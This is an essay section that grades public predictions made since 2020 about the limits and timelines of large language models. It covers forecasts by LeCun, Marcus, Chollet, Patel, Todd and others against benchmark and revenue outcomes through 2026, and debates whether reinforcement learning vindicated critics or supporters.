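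If laboratories really do wait to seek a replacement for LLMs, Lindy's law overestimates the chance that one arrives before transformative AI while scaling still works, which strengthens the case for descent from LLMs. But they don't wait entirely. Hassabis says that about half of Google DeepMind's effort goes into scaling and half into innovation, according to a transcript in Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, and Kantrowitz reports that his team is working on continual learning, among other problems. Some of that innovation will improve LLMs, so the split doesn't show how much effort goes into replacing them.

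Investors are also funding alternatives to LLMs. Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that Emulate, a start-up founded by former DeepMind researchers to build world models, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million. Such companies could have a design ready before LLMs stall, which would shorten the delay but also make it more likely that something other than an LLM reaches transformative AI first.

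The weakest step is the claim that a replacement will be available when companies need it. Alexander's list has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. One reader argued that researchers could have adopted backpropagation at least a decade earlier, so ideas can go unused for reasons other than a lack of computing power. Alexander answers that abundant computing power brings out new methods, and there is far more of it now than in the 1970s.

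A change of paradigm would face two practical obstacles. Today's chips suit transformers, as Rush noted, and might run a very different design badly. Investors might also withdraw if LLMs stalled, leaving laboratories short of money when they needed to experiment. Alexander replied that scaling seemed to hit a wall briefly in 2024 and investors waited to see what would happen, though he agreed that a stall of several years would do real damage. Another reader expected a delay of 6 to 12 months, since companies could keep improving their existing models through further training while they searched for a new approach.

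## How predictions made since 2020 have fared

Public predictions about LLMs since GPT-3 appeared in 2020 fall into three kinds, and many can now be checked. The first kind is about something LLMs will never do, and a prediction of this kind is refuted if an LLM does it once. The second is about dates, which can turn out too early or too late. The third is about what the first transformative system will consist of, and nobody can check these predictions until such a system exists.

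| Who and when | Prediction | Kind | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern Branwen, essayist, May 2020 | Ever larger networks will keep gaining abilities | Limits | Right, though size explains little of the gain since 2023 |
| Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, 2020 | Scaled-up deep learning could be enough for transformative AI, with an even chance by about 2050 | Dates | Open; Cotra moved the date to 2040 in 2022 |
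| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that objects on a table move when the table does | Limits | Wrong within 14 months |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning may be close to diminishing returns from scale | Limits | Partly right about pretraining, wrong about progress |
| LeCun, May 2023 | ChatGPT-style models will fade into obscurity within five years | Composition | Open until 2028 |
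| Chollet, June 2024 | LLMs are an off-ramp on the path to AGI | Composition | Open, but o3 did very well on his benchmark six months later |
| Press reports, November 2024 | Larger pretraining runs have stopped paying off | Limits | True of OpenAI until early 2026 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI will solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 | Dates | 28 years too late |
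| Marcus, December 2024 | AI will not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Limits | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within six months | Dates | Missed |
| Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, Anthropic, May 2025 | Agents will reliably do a person's taxes by the end of 2026 | Dates | Unsettled, with weeks left |
| Daniel Litt, mathematician, July 2025 | An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not clearly on the horizon | Dates | Claude proved it 16 months later |
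| Benjamin Todd, August 2025 | The best FrontierMath score will be 32% at the end of 2026 | Dates | 94% by September |
| Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI co-founder, October 2025 | Agents that can do an employee's job are about a decade away | Dates | Open |
| Douglas, late 2025 | Developers will solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026 | Dates | Missed, if the solution has to change the weights |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI will replace the work of all software developers within a year | Dates | Almost certain to miss |

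### Things LLMs would never do

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained on text, not even a GPT-5000, would ever learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said no text explains this. Fourteen months later OpenAI released GPT-4, which easily answered questions about such situations.

LeCun could reply that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and that by 2023 the interview was online with the answer in it. Changing the objects in the question addresses the problem of the answer being online. Alexander had already run a similar check, described in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Marcus had published questions that GPT-2 got wrong, including one about counting trophies on a table. In 2022 Alexander gave a later version of GPT-3 the same questions, plus a similar one for each in case OpenAI had trained the model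 on Marcus's examples. The newer model got most of them right.

LeCun wrongly expected that a model could learn that objects move with whatever they rest on only if a text explained it. Writers seldom explain that a cup moves with its tray, but they describe waiters, trains and earthquakes, and a model has to learn what happens to the cups to predict those passages well. His wider doubts about physical skill have held up better. In Artificial Analysis's test, the best general-purpose language model failed in 39 of 100 attempts to control a simulated humanoid.

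In the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Yann LeCun also said that continual learning, and to some extent RL, were not fundamental topics. He expected them to become obsolete, useless or easy once machines could learn predictive models of the world. No machine does that well yet, so the forecast is untested. But RL has since driven much of the progress in LLMs, so a company that had taken his advice in 2022 would have missed that progress.

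The evidence is mixed on Chollet's June 2024 claim that LLMs are an off-ramp on the path to AGI. That month, he and Knoop offered a large prize for a system that scored 85% on his first ARC benchmark within a limit on computation. Pretrained models had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to about 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 87.5%, using far more computation than the prize allowed. The slow progress before o3 supports his view that larger pretrained models would not acquire the skill ARC tests. o3's score counts against him only if o3 is an LLM, and he argued that it was doing something new.

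### A wall and a plateau

In March 2022, Marcus warned in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that the field might already be near diminishing returns. GPT-4 came out a year later and was far more capable than GPT-3, which made the essay look badly timed. But OpenAI's pretraining loss then barely moved for almost three years. In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new, larger pretraining runs at leading companies had fallen short of expectations.

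The reporters were right about the slowdown at OpenAI, but many readers wrongly concluded that AI itself was about to stall. Progress was speeding up as reasoning models arrived. Pretraining was not finished either, since OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply in early 2026.

Sutskever's description of the change is better than "plateau". He told Patel in November 2025 that the field was moving from "the age of scaling to the age of research", and Kaplan's account of Anthropic's progress a year later supports that description.

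Marcus has done better with short-term forecasts. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year no company would have released an improvement as large as the one expected from GPT-5, and that hallucinations would remain unsolved. Both forecasts held, although OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September. His longer lists are harder to score because they rely on words such as "reliably". In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4's reasoning about the physical world and mathematics would be unreliable. Marcus can defend that prediction as long as a model makes mistakes, while his critics can call it refuted once the model makes fewer than people do.

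His bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has clearer terms. Marcus wins unless AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests AI is close to doing this. Another is to turn mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check, and Claude has written a very long proof of its own in Lean. But three of the tasks require books, screenplays and scientific discoveries good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel Prize. Marcus wins if AI fails at all three, even if it does the other seven.

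### Test scores came early, and job replacement is late

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

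Todd's forecasts were higher than most. When he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, he forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate on METR's measure, which it did in April.

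He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated every percentage point as equally hard to gain, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, since each roughly doubles the odds of a right answer. Measured by odds, his miss on FrontierMath was very large. A score of 32% means odds of about 1 to 2, while 94% means about 16 to 1, which is 33 times higher.

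Some forecasters did well. Epoch AI compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The medians were also roughly right on a test of AI research skills, but about 13 points too low on simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking. The forecasters knew that o3 had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, which probably helped. Most of the LEAP panel expected a FrontierMath score below 40% at the end of 2026.

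The worst misses were about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem until about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few who foresaw the progress, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Willison (2025) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not." Litt listed obstacles such as long-term planning and unclear rewards but, more careful than Marcus, allowed that researchers might soon remove some or all of them. The proof arrived 16 months later.

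Predictions about work have mostly erred in the other direction. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses. Three of the misses were about people's jobs: Geoffrey Hinton's old remark that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one hit was a test result, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The scorecard covers only the most publicized predictions, so its 20% hit rate is not a fair measure of how well supporters of LLMs forecast in general.

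Fortune reported that Amodei told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. In the discussion itself, he said more cautiously that models might do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Even this weaker forecast looks unlikely to come true by January 2027. On FrontierCode 2.0, the best model writes a change that a maintainer would accept only about half the time, and Todd sees no large effect on employment so far. Amodei's forecast of Nobel-level research in several fields within two years looks much less far-fetched after the results in mathematics.

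Karpathy's forecast that agents would take about a decade may have been too cautious. Willison notes in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy meant agents you could use like an employee or an intern. Within a year, OpenAI said it had an automated research intern, but its agents still needed help with more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

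*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described the course of events that its authors considered most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. Two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to 75%. Revenue grew faster than they expected. The scenario's leading company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion by Todd's count.

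Cotra's 2020 report is harder to judge because its median date is still decades away. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and then asked when someone could afford it. The report assumed that better methods would halve the computation needed every two to three years, which is a factor of four to eight over six years. Patel and Han measured a factor of about 15 from 2019 to 2025, in small models and without counting reinforcement learning. One reader in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had pushed estimates like Cotra's too late, but admitted that this is very hard to test. Cotra's assumption that scaled deep learning could be enough has fared better than the date.

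### Patel's change of mind

Patel's forecasts are useful to check because he gave dates and reasons three times in 18 months. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and the same odds that it would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work, by 2032. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to build LLM tools for his podcast and found that they did not improve with practice. He also disagreed with Douglas and Bricken, who expected agents to handle a person's taxes by the end of 2026.

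Six months later he was, if anything, more doubtful about the near term. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected AGI in "the next decade or two" and human-level continual learning in another five to ten years. He thought companies wouldn't pay to train models on individual skills, such as using Excel, if they expected models to learn on the job soon. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher would discover the missing algorithm, as some people argued, because the researcher would lack a child's ability to learn.

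He also relied on an estimate by Ord that RL would need about a million times more computation to match the gain between GPT generations. Models improved quickly in 2026, and their training computation did not rise by anything like that factor. Either Ord's estimate was too pessimistic or better methods made it irrelevant.

By November 2026, Patel had reversed his view of automated research. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he now expected it by 2030 at the latest. AI's progress in mathematics had changed his mind. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why LLMs that knew so much about so many fields could not connect ideas into new discoveries. Since then, AI had produced hundreds of important results and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

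Patel concluded that LLMs could automate AI research without being able to learn on the job. He did not conclude that they had gained that ability, since he still can't use one as his video editor. Two people had made much the same argument to him in June 2025. A co-author of *AI 2027* gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, reasoning that automated coders would speed up the research needed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to automate AI research fully before it matched the best people at learning from few examples.

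His new forecast could be wrong too. He moved the date by years after about three months of rethinking, based mainly on evidence from the field where results are easiest to check. His forecasts about taxes and video editing will test whether that progress spreads to other fields, but neither date has arrived.

Douglas predicted that developers would solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. That hasn't happened in Patel's sense, since the leading models still learn during use only by keeping notes. In December 2025 Patel predicted that companies would release an early form of continual learning in 2026 and that the human version would take years longer, which is closer to what has happened.

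### LeCun's moving deadline

Sceptics have lost most of the settled arguments about the limits of LLMs. Supporters at AI companies have been wrong mainly about how soon AI would take over whole jobs. Neither side's claims about whether transformative AI will be built from LLMs have been tested. Hassabis, for example, said at Davos that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, though not from models built exactly like today's. LeCun's prediction that LLMs will soon be obsolete has the clearest deadline of these claims.

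Yann LeCun's prediction about LLMs goes back at least to May 2023, according to *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), a listener's notes. The usually quoted version, that LLMs will be "largely obsolete within five years", comes from a Newsweek interview in *Yann LeCun on JEPA* (2025). That wording is Newsweek's, and LeCun's own statement was conditional. The World Economic Forum has a transcript of his Davos remarks from three months before the interview, and Brown University reported on his April 2026 lecture.

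| When | What LeCun said | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | It would be fine if other researchers took five or ten years to realise that his approach was right | 2027 to 2032 |
| May 2023 | ChatGPT-style models will fade into obscurity within five years | 2028 |
| January 2025 | A new paradigm for AI architectures will emerge within three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| April 2025 | If his team's approach works within three to five years, there will be a much better paradigm for reasoning and planning | 2028 to 2030 |
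| April 2026 | "At the very best", people might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path towards human intelligence | 2031 |

LeCun's prediction got weaker as its deadline moved back. In 2023 he predicted that LLMs would disappear, and in 2026 he predicted at most that there would be some confidence about the route to human-level AI. The two predictions are compatible, because a new kind of assistant could replace ChatGPT long before anything matched human intelligence. But AMI Labs expects to take about five years to produce something it can sell, so a replacement by May 2028 would probably have to come from another company.

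So far LLMs show no sign of becoming obsolete. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Sales don't show that LLMs will lead to AGI, but they would eventually fall if LLMs were becoming obsolete.

At Davos in 2025 LeCun also said that within five years nobody sensible would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. This is the best version of his forecast to score because it allows for systems that still use an LLM to turn a plan into text. He will have been wrong if the leading assistants of January 2030 still use an LLM to choose their next step, and right if they plan with a learned world model and use an LLM only to talk, even if people still call them chatbots.

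### Who was right about reinforcement learning

RL made LLMs much better, and both sides can cite this as support for their view. Sceptics can say that developers had to add something new, so scaling had failed. Supporters can answer that the network still predicts tokens and that RL is only another stage of training. A reasonable way to assign credit is to check each person's statements from before o1 appeared in September 2024 about what LLMs lacked.

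- Sutton had argued for decades that intelligence comes from learning by reward, so he deserves the most credit among the critics. He also wanted that learning to continue for life, which today's models don't do.
- Chollet had called for a neural network that guides a search over programs. By his own account, o3 did something similar in natural language.
- Marcus had called for symbolic machinery. Proof checkers and code interpreters bear him out on tools, but he had not identified RL as the missing piece.
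- LeCun told researchers in 2024 to abandon RL, so its success counts against him. The notes on his 2023 talk do say that adding a planner or chain of thought to an LLM could solve the problem of accumulating errors, but they leave unclear whether this was his view or the note-taker's.

Some supporters' predictions have also been partly wrong. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis was that more sophisticated behaviour would emerge if developers simply trained ever larger networks. Larger networks did become more capable, but most of the progress since GPT-4 came from other changes. Todd's forecast has held up better. In March 2025 he named pretraining, RL, longer reasoning and scaffolding as four drivers that would all keep working through 2028, and so far they have. He wrote this after o1 had shown that RL worked, so he predicted only that it would continue to work.

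RL's results therefore show that the sceptics were right about version 1, the pretrained transformer alone. They also refute the stronger claim that LLMs could not improve further. Calling RL a rescue would be fair only if supporters now pretended that they had meant version 2 all along, when some had plainly meant version 1.

Sceptics also changed their tests as models passed them. Patel defended this in December 2025, writing that if someone had shown him Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that work involves more than he had realised. Revising a test is a legitimate way to learn from a failed prediction, provided the person admits the old test was wrong.

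The question of who deserves credit will come up again with continual learning, but this time Byrnes and Sutton have named the missing part in advance. If continual learning turns out to be necessary, they will deserve the credit even if people still call the resulting system an LLM.
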